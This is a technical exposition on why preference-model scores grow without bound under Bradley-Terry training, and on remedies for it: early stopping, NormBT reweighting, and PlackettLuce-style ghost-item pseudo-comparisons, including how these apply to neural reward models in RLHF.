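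For one pair with free scores and a small learning rate, Adam moves each score by about one learning rate per step, so the gap is about $2t$. At $t = 5$ the gap is about 10, compared with 2.2 for gradient descent. Adam also uses a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, to prevent division by zero. When the gradients fall well below this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent and the gap grows logarithmically. For a single pair, this happens only at gaps above about 18, where the model gives the loser about a one in a hundred million chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues argue that training seldom reaches gaps that large.

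Adam can also move $\theta$ toward a different direction than gradient descent does. Zhang and colleagues proved that under Adam, $\theta$ tends to the direction with the largest margin among vectors whose largest single weight has a given size. Gradient descent maximizes the margin among vectors of a given ordinary length. Their theorem assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step and found that it can tend to another direction. On one family of datasets, they proved that it reaches the same direction as gradient descent. Reward models train on batches between these two extremes, so two developers with the same data can end up with differently scaled scores and different rankings of new responses.

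The time $t$ in these formulas does not translate directly into steps of real training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the InstructGPT reward model with Adam on 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 520 steps. The learning rate started at $9 \times 10^{-6}$ and fell to a tenth of that, so no weight could move by more than about 0.003. If the scores were free parameters, such a short run would leave all gaps close to zero. But each score depends on all six billion of the model's weights, so tiny changes can add up to a large gap.

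### Responses that look alike to the model

In a reward model, the speed also differs from pair to pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the size of a Bradley-Terry update into two factors. The first is the prediction error. The second is the distance $D = \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$ between the hidden states of the winning and the losing response. For the weights of the head, the length of the gradient is exactly

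$$(1 - \sigma(d)) \, D.$$

For the whole network, the paper proves only an upper bound of this form, up to a constant factor, and assumes that the network's derivatives change smoothly with the hidden state.

For a single pair and a head on fixed layers, the growth formula becomes $d + e^d = 1 + D^2 t$. The distance $D$ is squared because it affects both how far the weights move and how much a given weight change alters the gap. Free scores correspond to $D^2 = 2$. At $t = 10$, a pair at distance 1 has a gap of 2.2 and a pair at distance 10 has a gap of 6.9, even though an annotator judged each pair once and may have found both choices equally clear.

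Response pairs that differ only by a subtle error therefore tend to produce smaller gradients, because their hidden states are close together. Two programs that differ in one variable name have nearly the same hidden states, while a refusal and a harmful answer have very different ones. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with almost equal prediction errors and found that gradients within each group still grew with the distance between hidden states. In RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

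Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by the recent average distance divided by that pair's own distance. The average must be a running one because distances shift considerably during training. Without it, the modified loss did worse than the standard one. The paper compared the two losses on two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs, with these RewardBench accuracies in percent:

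| Base model and data | Average: standard | Average: NormBT | Reasoning: standard | Reasoning: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The average gains are modest, between 1.2 and 1.7 points, but appear in all four settings. Five repetitions with different random seeds on half of the Unified-Feedback sample gave a similar average gain of 1.5 points, and 5.2 points on reasoning. The reward models also selected better responses from sets of up to about 400 candidates. However, all these runs used gradient descent with momentum, and the gains may differ with Adam, which rescales updates in its own way. The method also gives more weight to pairs of near-duplicate responses, whose labels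 may be little more than noise. The paper used datasets with few such pairs, partly because it removed pairs with equal ratings.

NormBT changes how fast the gaps grow but does not limit them, because multiplying each pair's loss by a positive number leaves perfectly separated data separated. The growth still depends on distance. For a single pair and a head on fixed layers, NormBT replaces $D^2$ with $D$ times the average distance. With an average distance of 5.5, the gaps of 2.2 and 6.9 become about 4.0 and 6.3.

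### Why developers stop after one pass

Reward modellers learned early to keep training short. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to train the reward model and the language model as a single network. They had at most 60,000 samples for the reward model but two million episodes for the language model. They kept the networks separate because joint training would have required many epochs on the reward model's samples, and the reward model would have overfitted.

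Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for one epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference to its performance, but training for more epochs quickly led to overfitting, and validation loss clearly rose. The same overfitting explains why shuffling the pairs from each ranking into the dataset hurt the model so much. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled pairs can use the same response for eight separate updates, much like eight epochs. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch improved both validation accuracy and validation loss, so the shuffled model had learned worse rankings, not just larger gaps.

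The growth formula alone does not explain such a sharp change, since doubling the training time adds only about 0.7 to a large gap. More importantly, every pair in the first epoch is new to the model, so each step lowers, on average, the expected loss on new pairs. That loss is lowest at a finite gap if people disagree often enough. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 if all pairs were equally contested. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower its loss by memorising individual verdicts. Other people's disagreement no longer limits the gap on a memorised pair, because it does not appear in the training data for that pair.

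Later evidence on longer training is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, and the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes responses longer, usually kept models from the first or second epoch. When it trained for five epochs to study the dynamics, accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly. The two results are compatible because larger gaps can raise the loss without changing the order of the scores.

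*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a more severe failure. Reward models memorised heavily, and their performance collapsed in a second epoch over the same data. Cohere responded by using more data instead of more epochs, with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples and then a second stage on 350,000 better ones at a much lower learning rate. It also used soft labels, such as a probability of 0.999 for the best-supported preferences. The best-fitting score gap for that label is finite, at 6.9, so unbounded growth is unlikely to be the whole cause of the collapse.

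In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still describes training reward models for one epoch as the most common practice. Xie and colleagues also trained all their models for one epoch.

Early stopping can also protect against chance results in rarely compared pairs. In the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues, suppose the first option wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second but loses its only comparison with the third. With free scores and a summed loss, the gap between the first two options almost reaches its correct value of 1 by $t = 0.01$. The third option overtakes the first at about $t = 0.6$, so a developer who stops between those times gets the right winner.

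But the scores at that point depend on how often each option was compared and with which opponents, as well as on preference strength. Zhu and colleagues show that after one step from equal scores, the gap between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). The first option has 461 net wins, the second has −462 and the third has 1. The second and third options are equally good, but the third scores far higher because the second lost most of its many comparisons with a stronger opponent.

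Longer training does not put all gaps on a common scale either. Suppose A wins two of three comparisons in one pair and the only comparison in another. With free scores, the first gap soon settles at 0.69. The second is 2.9 at $t = 10$, about four times as large, and 7.6 at $t = 1{,}000$, eleven times as large. The annotators' judgements are the same at both times, so the change in the ratio comes entirely from the learning rate and the stopping time.

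## How comparisons with a ghost item make worths finite

Stopping training early gives finite gaps between scores, but their size depends on the learning rate and the stopping time. The PlackettLuce package instead adds invented data so that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. An optimiser that converges then finds the same scores whatever its step size.

### The method

Turner and colleagues add one hypothetical item, called a ghost item, to the data. *Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings* (Turner, Kosmidis and Firth, 2026) describes the current version of the package, in which the ghost item has a fixed score of 0, equivalent to a worth of 1. Each real item receives $\varepsilon$ invented wins and $\varepsilon$ invented losses against the ghost item, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ by default. The package fits the scores by maximising the joint likelihood of the real rankings and these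 pseudo-comparisons.

Half a win is simply a win with a weight of one half: the fit multiplies its log-probability by 0.5. The real rankings keep their full weight. An item with score $r_i$ beats the ghost item with probability $\sigma(r_i)$, so a full win adds $\log(1+e^{-r_i})$ to the loss and a full defeat adds $\log(1+e^{r_i})$. The total loss is therefore

$$L(r) = L_{\text{data}}(r) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left[\log(1+e^{r_i}) + \log(1+e^{-r_i})\right],$$

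where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the real rankings.

Suppose again that A beats B once. With the default weight, A has 1.5 wins and 0.5 losses, and B has the reverse. The package's default algorithm adjusts the worths until each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which happens when A scores 0.76 and B scores −0.76. A then has an 82 percent chance of beating B and a 68 percent chance of beating the ghost item. Over one real comparison with B and two half-comparisons with the ghost item, A's expected number of wins is 0.82 + 0.68 = 1.5.

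A faster algorithm by Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, makes it easy to see where the plain fit breaks down. It updates one worth at a time by the rule

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\alpha_j/(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$. The denominator counts only losses. Without the ghost item A has none, so the first update divides by zero and A's worth becomes infinite. With the ghost item, A's half-loss makes the denominator positive. If both worths start at 1, the first round gives A a worth of 3 and B a worth of 0.5. The second round gives 2.14 and 0.47, almost the final values of 2.13 and 0.47.

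### Why every score is finite

One proof uses the win-loss network. Every real item has beaten the ghost item and lost to it, so a path of wins leads from any item to any other through the ghost item. The network is therefore strongly connected, which satisfies Ford's condition for a finite best fit. The fit remains finite with fractional weights because, if the range of scores grows without limit, the model's probability for some observed result tends to zero, and so does that probability raised to the power $\varepsilon$. Both pseudo-wins and pseudo-losses are necessary, because if the package added only wins, an item that had never lost would still have an infinite score.

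The other proof uses the size of the added loss. For any score $r$,

$$\log(1+e^{r}) + \log(1+e^{-r}) = |r| + 2\log(1+e^{-|r|}) \ge |r|,$$

so each item adds at least $\varepsilon|r|$ to the total. The data loss cannot be negative. If any score goes to infinity in either direction, the total loss therefore goes to infinity too, and its minimum must lie at finite scores.

This argument also limits how large the scores can be. If all scores are zero, each item adds $2\varepsilon\log 2$ to the loss, and the data loss has some finite value $L_0$. The best fit cannot have a higher total loss than this, so for $n$ items

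$$\sum_i |r_i| \le \frac{L_0}{\varepsilon} + 2n\log 2.$$

For one pair judged once, $L_0$ is $\log 2$, and the bound with the default weight is 4.16. This is loose, since the actual sum is 1.51, but the general bound holds for any set of rankings and for both the pairwise and the listwise loss.

Even a tiny $\varepsilon$ is enough to keep the scores finite. As the gap $d$ in a unanimous pair grows, the slope of the data loss shrinks towards zero, because its size is the prediction error $\sigma(-d)$. The slope of the added loss is $\varepsilon\tanh(r/2)$, which rises towards $\varepsilon$ as the score $r$ grows. At some finite gap, moving the scores further from zero therefore raises the added loss by as much as it lowers the data loss.

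The best fit is also unique. The data loss is convex in the scores, as Hunter shows, and the added loss is strictly convex, so their sum has only one minimum. Fixing the ghost item's score at 0 also removes the arbitrary offset. Every item therefore has a definite score, even when no real comparison links it to the others. In the earlier example of two unconnected pairs, A with B and C with D, all four items now score 0. If A then beats C once, B's fitted chance of beating D is 69 percent, compared with 100 percent under plain maximum likelihood.

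### One pair judged once

For a single pair, one can find the gap from the condition that the slopes balance. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero for each item gives

$$\sigma(-d) = \varepsilon\tanh(r_A/2), \qquad \sigma(-d) = -\varepsilon\tanh(r_B/2).$$

The two scores must therefore be equal in size and opposite in sign, so $r_A = d/2$ and

$$\sigma(-d) = \varepsilon\tanh(d/4).$$

As $d$ increases from zero, the left side falls from one half towards zero and the right side rises from zero towards $\varepsilon$, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of $d$.

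| Weight $\varepsilon$ | Gap $d$ | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 2.76 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 4.78 | 99.2% |

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the gap is close to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold reduction in the weight adds about 2.3 to the gap. Late in gradient descent without a ghost item, each tenfold increase in training time adds the same amount. A small $\varepsilon$ gives about the same gap as training without a ghost item for a time of $1/(2\varepsilon)$. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ corresponds to a training time of 50, at which the gap without a ghost item is 4.57.

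If $m$ annotators judge the pair and all prefer A, the data loss is $m$ times as large. The condition becomes $\sigma(-d) = (\varepsilon/m)\tanh(d/4)$, so ten judgements at a weight of 0.5 give the same gap as one at 0.05. With the default weight, ten unanimous judgements give a gap of 3.34, a hundred give 5.43 and a thousand give 7.64. With the ghost item, as with early stopping, stronger evidence therefore gives a larger gap, but here the gap does not depend on the learning rate.

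When annotators disagree, the pseudo-comparisons matter much less. If A wins two comparisons out of three, they reduce the gap only from 0.69 to 0.59, and if A wins 200 out of 300, the gap stays at 0.69. With the default ghost item, the gap after one unanimous judgement is 2.6 times as large as the gap after a two-to-one result. This ratio no longer depends on the stopping time, but it does depend on the weight, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 6.9.

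Whole rankings work the same way. If one annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, the listwise loss with default pseudo-comparisons gives them scores of 1.23, 0.02 and −1.26. The fitted model gives that ranking a probability of 57 percent.

### The pseudo-comparisons as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of a parameter is before one sees the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, up to a constant. The pseudo-comparisons multiply the likelihood by $[\sigma(r)\,\sigma(-r)]^{\varepsilon}$ for each item. If the product of these factors is the prior, the package's estimates are the scores with the highest posterior density.

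Plain maximum likelihood corresponds to a flat prior on the scores, which Newman identifies as the source of the infinite estimates. A flat prior over the whole real line puts almost all its weight on very large scores, and perfectly consistent data do not rule them out.

The ghost-item prior is easier to picture as a distribution over $p = \sigma(r)$, the chance that an item beats the ghost item. Since $dp/dr = p(1-p)$, converting the density from $r$ to $p$ divides it by $p(1-p)$. The result is proportional to

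$$p^{\varepsilon-1}(1-p)^{\varepsilon-1},$$

which is the Beta($\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$) distribution. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is uniform, so every chance of beating the ghost item is equally plausible in advance. Newman considers this the most natural choice and derives it by assuming exactly that about a player's chance against an average opponent.

At the default of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the prior on scores has a single peak at zero, even though the density of $p$ is lowest at even odds and rises without limit towards 0 and 1. The two shapes differ because the short interval of $p$ from 0.99 to 1 covers all scores above 4.6, so its probability is spread thinly over a long range. The package maximises the posterior density of the scores, not of $p$, so the prior pulls scores towards zero. The prior is still weak, with 95 percent of its weight on scores between −6.5 and 6.5, compared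 with −3.7 and 3.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

The idea is older than the PlackettLuce package. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) reports that ratings of American college hockey teams gave each team half a fictitious win and half a fictitious loss as early as 1993. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) describes the general version, in which each team plays $2\varepsilon$ fictitious games against a team with a score of zero and wins half of them.

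Whelan compares several priors by four requirements for a fair rating system. A prior should treat all teams alike, stay the same if wins and losses swap roles, and be a proper distribution, with a total probability of 1. Adding a team that has played nobody should also not change what the prior implies about the others. The ghost-item prior and a normal distribution on each score meet all four requirements. The flat prior is not a proper distribution. A Dirichlet distribution, a common prior for positive numbers that sum to 1, changes when wins and losses swap roles if it is applied to the worths.

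Medical statisticians use the same penalty in logistic regression, under the name log-F prior. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* gives the amount that the log-F($m$, $m$) prior adds to the log-likelihood for a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\frac{m\beta}{2} - m\log(1+e^{\beta}).$$

With $\beta = r$ and $m = 2\varepsilon$, this equals the ghost item's contribution, so the default weight of 0.5 corresponds to log-F(1,1). *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* explains that $m$ is the number of observations the prior adds. At the default weight, the ghost item adds half a win and half a loss, which together count as one observation.

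Greenland and Mansournia (2015), in *Penalization, bias reduction, and default priors*, proposed log-F(1,1) as a default prior for logistic regression. In a passage quoted by Gelman (2014), they say they chose it mainly because it is simple to implement and interpret. The prior's strength can also be based on knowledge of the subject. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* suggests starting from a range that is likely to contain the true odds, such as 1/40 to 40. For an item's odds of beating the ghost item, that range corresponds to a weight of about 1.

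### How it differs from Firth's correction

David Firth, who co-wrote the package, introduced another remedy in 1993. His method multiplies the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior, the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. This matrix measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. Firth designed the method to reduce bias, and the bias of its estimates shrinks faster than that of maximum likelihood as the sample grows.

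For one pair with the gap as the only parameter, the information is $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$, so Firth's correction adds half a win for A over B and half a win for B over A. After A's one real win, A has 1.5 wins out of 2, a probability of 75 percent and a gap of 1.10. Log-F(1,1) gives the same answer when applied directly to the gap. The ghost item gives a larger gap, 1.51, because its half-wins and half-losses compare each item with a third one midway between them instead of comparing A with B directly. With ten unanimous judgements, the gap is 3.04 under Firth's correction and 3.34 with the ghost item. With a thousand, the gaps are 7.60 and 7.64.

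With more items, Firth's penalty does not split into one term per item as the ghost item's does, because the information matrix depends on all the items and the pattern of comparisons among them. Firth's penalty also fails Whelan's fourth requirement. Suppose two teams play each other twice. The chance that they win one game each is 25 percent under the Jeffreys prior for two teams but about 22 percent under the Jeffreys prior for three, even though the third team has played neither of them.

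### Four drivers who always finished last

The 2002 NASCAR data cover 36 races and 87 drivers. Hunter had to leave out the four drivers who always finished last, but Turner and colleagues kept them and used default pseudo-comparisons. All scores in the table are relative to A. Cameron, the first driver alphabetically.

| Driver | Maximum likelihood, 83 drivers | Ghost item, 87 drivers |
|---|---|---|
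| P. J. Jones | 4.15 | 3.20 |
| Scott Pruett | 3.62 | 2.77 |
| Mark Martin | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| Dick Trickle | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Jason Hedlesky | not estimated | −1.59 |
| Gary Bradberry | not estimated | −1.74 |
| Randy Renfrow | not estimated | −1.77 |
| Andy Hillenburg | not estimated | −2.17 |

Jones and Pruett each drove in a single race, finishing fourth and sixth, and their leads over Cameron shrink by almost a quarter. Martin drove in all 36 races, and Martin's lead shrinks by only 8 percent. Trickle's score moves slightly away from zero because the ghost item draws scores towards its own score, not towards Cameron's. Cameron, who entered one race and finished 42nd, also has a score that moves, and this affects every figure in the right-hand column because the scores are measured relative to Cameron's.

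The four drivers who always finished last now have finite scores, but with standard errors between 1.81 and 1.90. For Hillenburg, the usual 95 percent interval runs from −5.7 to 1.4. Hillenburg's fitted chance of beating Cameron is about 10 percent, with an interval from 0.3 to 80 percent. None of the four drivers' scores differs significantly from Cameron's.

Part of this uncertainty comes from Cameron, because one race gives little information about a driver. The package therefore also computes a quasi standard error for each driver, which does not depend on the choice of reference. Combining two drivers' quasi standard errors approximates the standard error of the gap between them. Across all 3,741 pairs, the approximation was at most 0.7 percent too low and at most 6.7 percent too high.

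The finite scores of these four drivers also depend on the weight $\varepsilon$. The races show only that each of them lost to everyone, which is compatible with any sufficiently low score. Hillenburg's −2.17 balances those defeats against half a win over the ghost item. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would lower all four scores, and they would fall without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

### Why the package uses it by default, and what it costs

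The package adds pseudo-comparisons even when the real network is strongly connected and a finite fit already exists. Turner and colleagues justify this by saying the shrinkage typically reduces the bias and variance of the estimates.

Suppose A's true chance of beating B is two in three, a log-worth gap of 0.69, and annotators compare the two five times. Sometimes one side wins all five, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap infinite, so the estimate has neither a finite mean nor a finite variance. With the default ghost item, the largest possible estimate is 2.76, and the average over all samples is 0.76, close to the true 0.69.

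The method is less accurate when the true gap is very large. If the true gap is 5, A has a 99.3 percent chance of winning each time and will almost always win all five comparisons. The fitted gap is then 2.76, which gives A a 94 percent chance of winning. Only more comparisons could show that the preference is stronger.

Pseudo-comparisons distort scores most in small datasets, because each item adds pseudo-comparisons with a total weight of $2\varepsilon$, however little real data there is about it. In the NASCAR data, the pseudo-comparisons have a total weight of 87, against 1,512 choices in the real races. In the example with four items and five comparisons, where D's score was infinite, they have a total weight of four. There the default fit puts D 1.15 below A, but it also reduces B's lead over A from 0.84 to 0.52 and C's from 0.42 to 0.14, although both leads were already finite. The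 imbalance is more extreme when the data are a single pair of responses judged once, because the pseudo-comparisons then have twice the weight of the annotator's judgement.

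## What the guarantee still gives a reward model

A reward model can use the same pseudo-comparisons as the PlackettLuce package. The ghost item keeps its score of 0, and every response in the training data gets $\varepsilon$ wins and $\varepsilon$ losses against it. But the scores now come from a network with shared parameters $\theta$. For $N$ rankings of $K$ responses each, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ell_n(\theta) + \varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\log(1+e^{r_{nk}}) + \log(1+e^{-r_{nk}})\right)\right],$$

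where $r_{nk}$ is the score of the $k$-th response in ranking $n$ and $\ell_n$ is the listwise loss for that ranking. Developers train on small batches of rankings, and one training step looks like this:

```
take B rankings, each with its K responses in order, best first
r     = reward_model(prompts, responses)      # B rows of K scores
data  = for each row, sum over k < K of  logsumexp(r[k..K]) - r[k]
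ghost = for each row, sum over all k of  softplus(r[k]) + softplus(-r[k])
loss  = average over the B rows of  data + eps * ghost
update the parameters with the gradient of loss
```

Here softplus(x) is $\log(1+e^x)$, and logsumexp is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The ghost's score is a constant, so the new term needs no extra pass through the network.

The weight $\varepsilon$ is easy to change by accident. Averaging the ghost term over all responses, instead of summing it within each ranking, divides $\varepsilon$ by $K$. Splitting a ranking of nine responses into pairs and adding the ghost term to both responses in every pair multiplies $\varepsilon$ by eight.

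### Limits on the training scores

No published study appears to have trained a neural reward model with this loss, so the limits below are mathematical derivations, not experimental results.

Suppose the network can give every response a score of zero, which any network with a linear head can do by setting the head's weights and constant to zero. All orders are then equally likely, so each ranking has probability $1/K!$ and a listwise loss of $\log K!$. The earlier limit on the sum of free scores requires only that the total loss is no higher than at zero scores, so it also holds for any network parameters that meet this condition. With a data loss of $N\log K!$ at zero scores, dividing that limit by the number of responses, $NK$, gives a limit on the average size of the training scores:

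$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n,k}|r_{nk}| \;\le\; \frac{\log K!}{K\varepsilon} + 2\log 2.$$

For rankings of four responses and the default weight of 0.5, the limit on the average is 2.98. It does not depend on the number of rankings or on how the network computes its scores. It also holds when the rankings are perfectly consistent, where the listwise loss alone would allow an average of any size.

The limit holds for any saved version of the model whose training loss is low enough, even if its parameters are not the best fit. A developer can check this by computing the total loss over the training set. With four responses per ranking and the default weight, the loss is low enough if it is at most 5.95 per ranking, its value when all scores are zero. A new model may start slightly above that value, because developers usually give the head small random weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time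 Steerable Reward Models*, for example, draws these weights with a variance of about one divided by the length of the hidden state, which typically produces initial scores with a magnitude of around 1.

The same inequality limits how many scores can be large. With four responses per ranking and the default weight, at most 18 percent of the training responses can have scores with an absolute value above 10, and at most 1.6 percent above 100.

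For a single response the guarantee is much weaker. Every other response adds at least $2\varepsilon\log 2$ to the loss, and in the worst case the whole remainder comes from one score:

$$|r_{nk}| \;\le\; \frac{N\log K!}{\varepsilon} + 2\log 2.$$

With 10,000 rankings of four responses, the upper limit on a score is about 63,600. This limit is finite, but it grows with the dataset and is far too high to be useful.

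With free scores and separate prompts, the second limit holds with $N = 1$, which gives 7.7 for four responses. The total loss is then a sum of one loss per prompt, and the best fit minimises each independently, so no prompt's loss at the best fit can exceed its value at zero scores.

### How one score can become very large

With shared parameters, lowering one extreme score can make the fit worse on thousands of other responses. Take a reward model whose only feature is length, measured in hundreds of words above or below a typical response. In each ordinary pair, a response with feature 1 beats a response with feature −1. In one further pair, a response that is 10,000 words longer than usual, with feature 100, beats a typical response with feature 0. The longer response always wins, so without pseudo-comparisons the weight on length would be infinite. With the default ghost item, the best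 fit depends on the number of ordinary pairs:

| Ordinary pairs | Weight on length | Score of the very long response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 71 |

With free scores, the very long response would score 0.76 in all three cases. Here, once its score is large, raising the weight by 0.01 adds 0.5 to the loss from its pseudo-comparisons, however many ordinary pairs there are. But the benefit of separating the ordinary pairs grows with their number. With 1,000 ordinary pairs, the overall fit improves even though one score rises to 71, and the average score is only 0.74 in size.

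The score can therefore grow with $N$, as the second limit does. If the long response's feature always equals the number of ordinary pairs, the weight stays at 0.34 and the score is 0.34 times that number. The limit given by the formula is about four times this score.

A very flexible network can avoid this compromise. If it can give every training response any score, it can minimize the loss for each prompt separately, so its best fit on the training data is the same as with free scores. Extreme training scores are more likely in a model that has too few parameters to fit each response separately, or that has not trained long enough. Most transformers also rescale the final hidden state to a roughly constant length, so one response's hidden state cannot be a hundred times longer than the others, but it can still have an unusually large component in the one direction that the head uses.

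### A constant or a real response

Developers could replace the constant with a real reference response to each prompt, scored by the same network. RLHF already uses such references to set the offset of the reward. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes earlier work that subtracted the score of a reference response from the reward. The reference was either written by a person or sampled from the language model before reinforcement learning. This subtraction leaves every gap unchanged, so it does not prevent infinite gaps.

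*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if the reward of one reference action is known, the reward function that maximises the likelihood is unique. The known reward determines the offset when a finite maximum exists. But fixing B's score at 0 does not make A's score finite if A has no losses.

Pseudo-comparisons against a real reference would supply them. If the reference scores $r_0$, the derivation above limits the average size of $r - r_0$, again to 2.98 for four responses and the default weight. The prompt's offset becomes arbitrary again, because the reference's score can shift together with the scores of the other responses. Scoring the reference also adds 25% to the work for rankings of four responses and 50% for pairs.

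A larger problem is that the invented results would then concern real text. If the reference is a good answer and one of the responses is gibberish, half a win for the gibberish is wrong. Because the network's parameters are shared across texts, it would generalise from this false result to similar texts. A constant has no features from which the network could generalise. If developers have a good reference response, it would be better to have annotators rank it with the other responses, so that its wins and losses are real.

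A fixed anchor can also have a practical meaning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an "I don't know" option with a reward of zero, so a wrong answer can score below it. If annotators compared responses with that option, a positive score would mean that a response was better than no answer.

### One ghost for all prompts or one for each

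When all prompts share one ghost with a score of 0, the loss puts their responses on a common scale, even though no annotator has compared responses to different prompts. If each response's score is a free parameter, the pseudo-comparisons alone determine each prompt's offset. At the best fit, the average probability that a prompt's responses beat the ghost is then exactly one half, however good or bad the responses are.

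Suppose one prompt has two wrong answers and another has two correct ones, and an annotator judges each pair once. With free scores, the preferred answer in each pair scores 0.76 and the other scores −0.76. The fitted model therefore gives the preferred wrong answer an 82 percent chance of beating the rejected correct one. This figure comes entirely from the prior. Turner and colleagues describe that prior as exchangeable, meaning that all items have equal worth before the data come in. This is a reasonable starting point for drivers in one championship, but for prompts it amounts to assuming that responses to hard questions are as good as responses to easy ones.

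Shared parameters can partly correct this. If the model learns from other prompts that correct answers beat wrong ones, it may score both correct answers above both wrong ones. The evidence for that difference is real but indirect. But the common ghost works against this correction, because the model can lower its loss by recognising each prompt and moving its scores back towards zero. The *Poolwise* models that learned only differences within prompts chose worse responses from a mixed pool. A common ghost would give such models no new information about which prompts have better responses.

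The alternative is to give each prompt its own ghost, with a score that training adjusts. The average score of the prompt's responses can approximate it. This limits how far responses lie from their prompt's ghost but leaves the prompt's offset free. The two versions differ only when parameters are shared. If each response has its own free score, both give exactly the same score gaps between responses to a prompt, because each prompt's scores can move together until they are centred on the common ghost.

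Glickman's *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) makes a similar distinction for sports ratings. Invented games between the real competitors shrink only the gaps between them. Games against a "phantom player" with a fixed rating also place competitors who have never met on a common scale. Developers who need only comparisons within a prompt have little reason to set that common scale. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for instance, fits a separate regularised Bradley-Terry model to each group of attempts at a programming task. It re-centres the scores after each iteration because only their relative values affect the reward.

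Fixing the offset does not by itself limit the gaps between scores. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, with weights of up to 0.1, and left it out of the default setup. This penalty would not prevent scores of 50 and −50, because they add up to zero.

Developers who want scores that are comparable across prompts can also ask annotators to mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable. Adding a logistic loss on these labels to the listwise loss removes the freedom to shift all scores together, and the differences between prompts would then come from human judgements. The ghost term for one response is already $2\varepsilon$ times a logistic loss, with the label set to one half, midway between good and bad. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) discusses a loss of this form for search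 results, with real labels in place of the halves. Real labels can also be perfectly consistent, so a finite fit would still require a small number of pseudo-comparisons.

### How much weight

Developers can give each response a fixed weight, or give each ranking a fixed total and divide it among its responses. The choice matters when rankings differ in length. The table shows the limit on the average size of the scores when each response has a weight of 0.5 and when the weights in each ranking add up to 1. The two schemes are identical for pairs.

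| Responses per ranking | Weight of 0.5 per response | Total weight of 1 per ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 2.98 | 4.56 |
| 9 | 4.23 | 14.19 |

A fixed weight per response is a safer default than a fixed total weight per ranking. With a fixed total, the score limit for nine responses is almost seven times the limit for pairs. A longer ranking contains more evidence, which is a reason to allow larger scores, but all nine positions come from one annotator.

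If several annotators rank the same responses, each response should get its pseudo-comparisons only once. If they are added again for every annotator, they increase as fast as the real comparisons. A thousand unanimous judgements of a pair would then give a score gap of 1.51, the same as a single judgement, instead of 7.64.

Near-copies raise a related problem, since five paraphrases of one answer get five sets of pseudo-comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study a similar regularised likelihood, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2$ on each response to guarantee that a solution exists. They show that adding near-copies of a response can change the fitted rewards considerably, because the rewards depend on each response's average win rate, which depends on how many copies of each opponent are in the data. Their remedy gives less weight to responses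 that resemble others. In a test with neural networks on answers to a single prompt, near-copies changed the rewards significantly less than under the standard method. Developers could divide $\varepsilon$ among near-copies in the same way.

Glickman suggests choosing the weight by asking how likely the winner of a single comparison should be to win again. For a pair judged once with free scores, a weight of about 1.1, roughly twice the package's default, gives a probability of 73 percent, which matches the agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators. In a reward model, this weight is only a starting point, because other pairs also provide evidence about the gap between the two scores.

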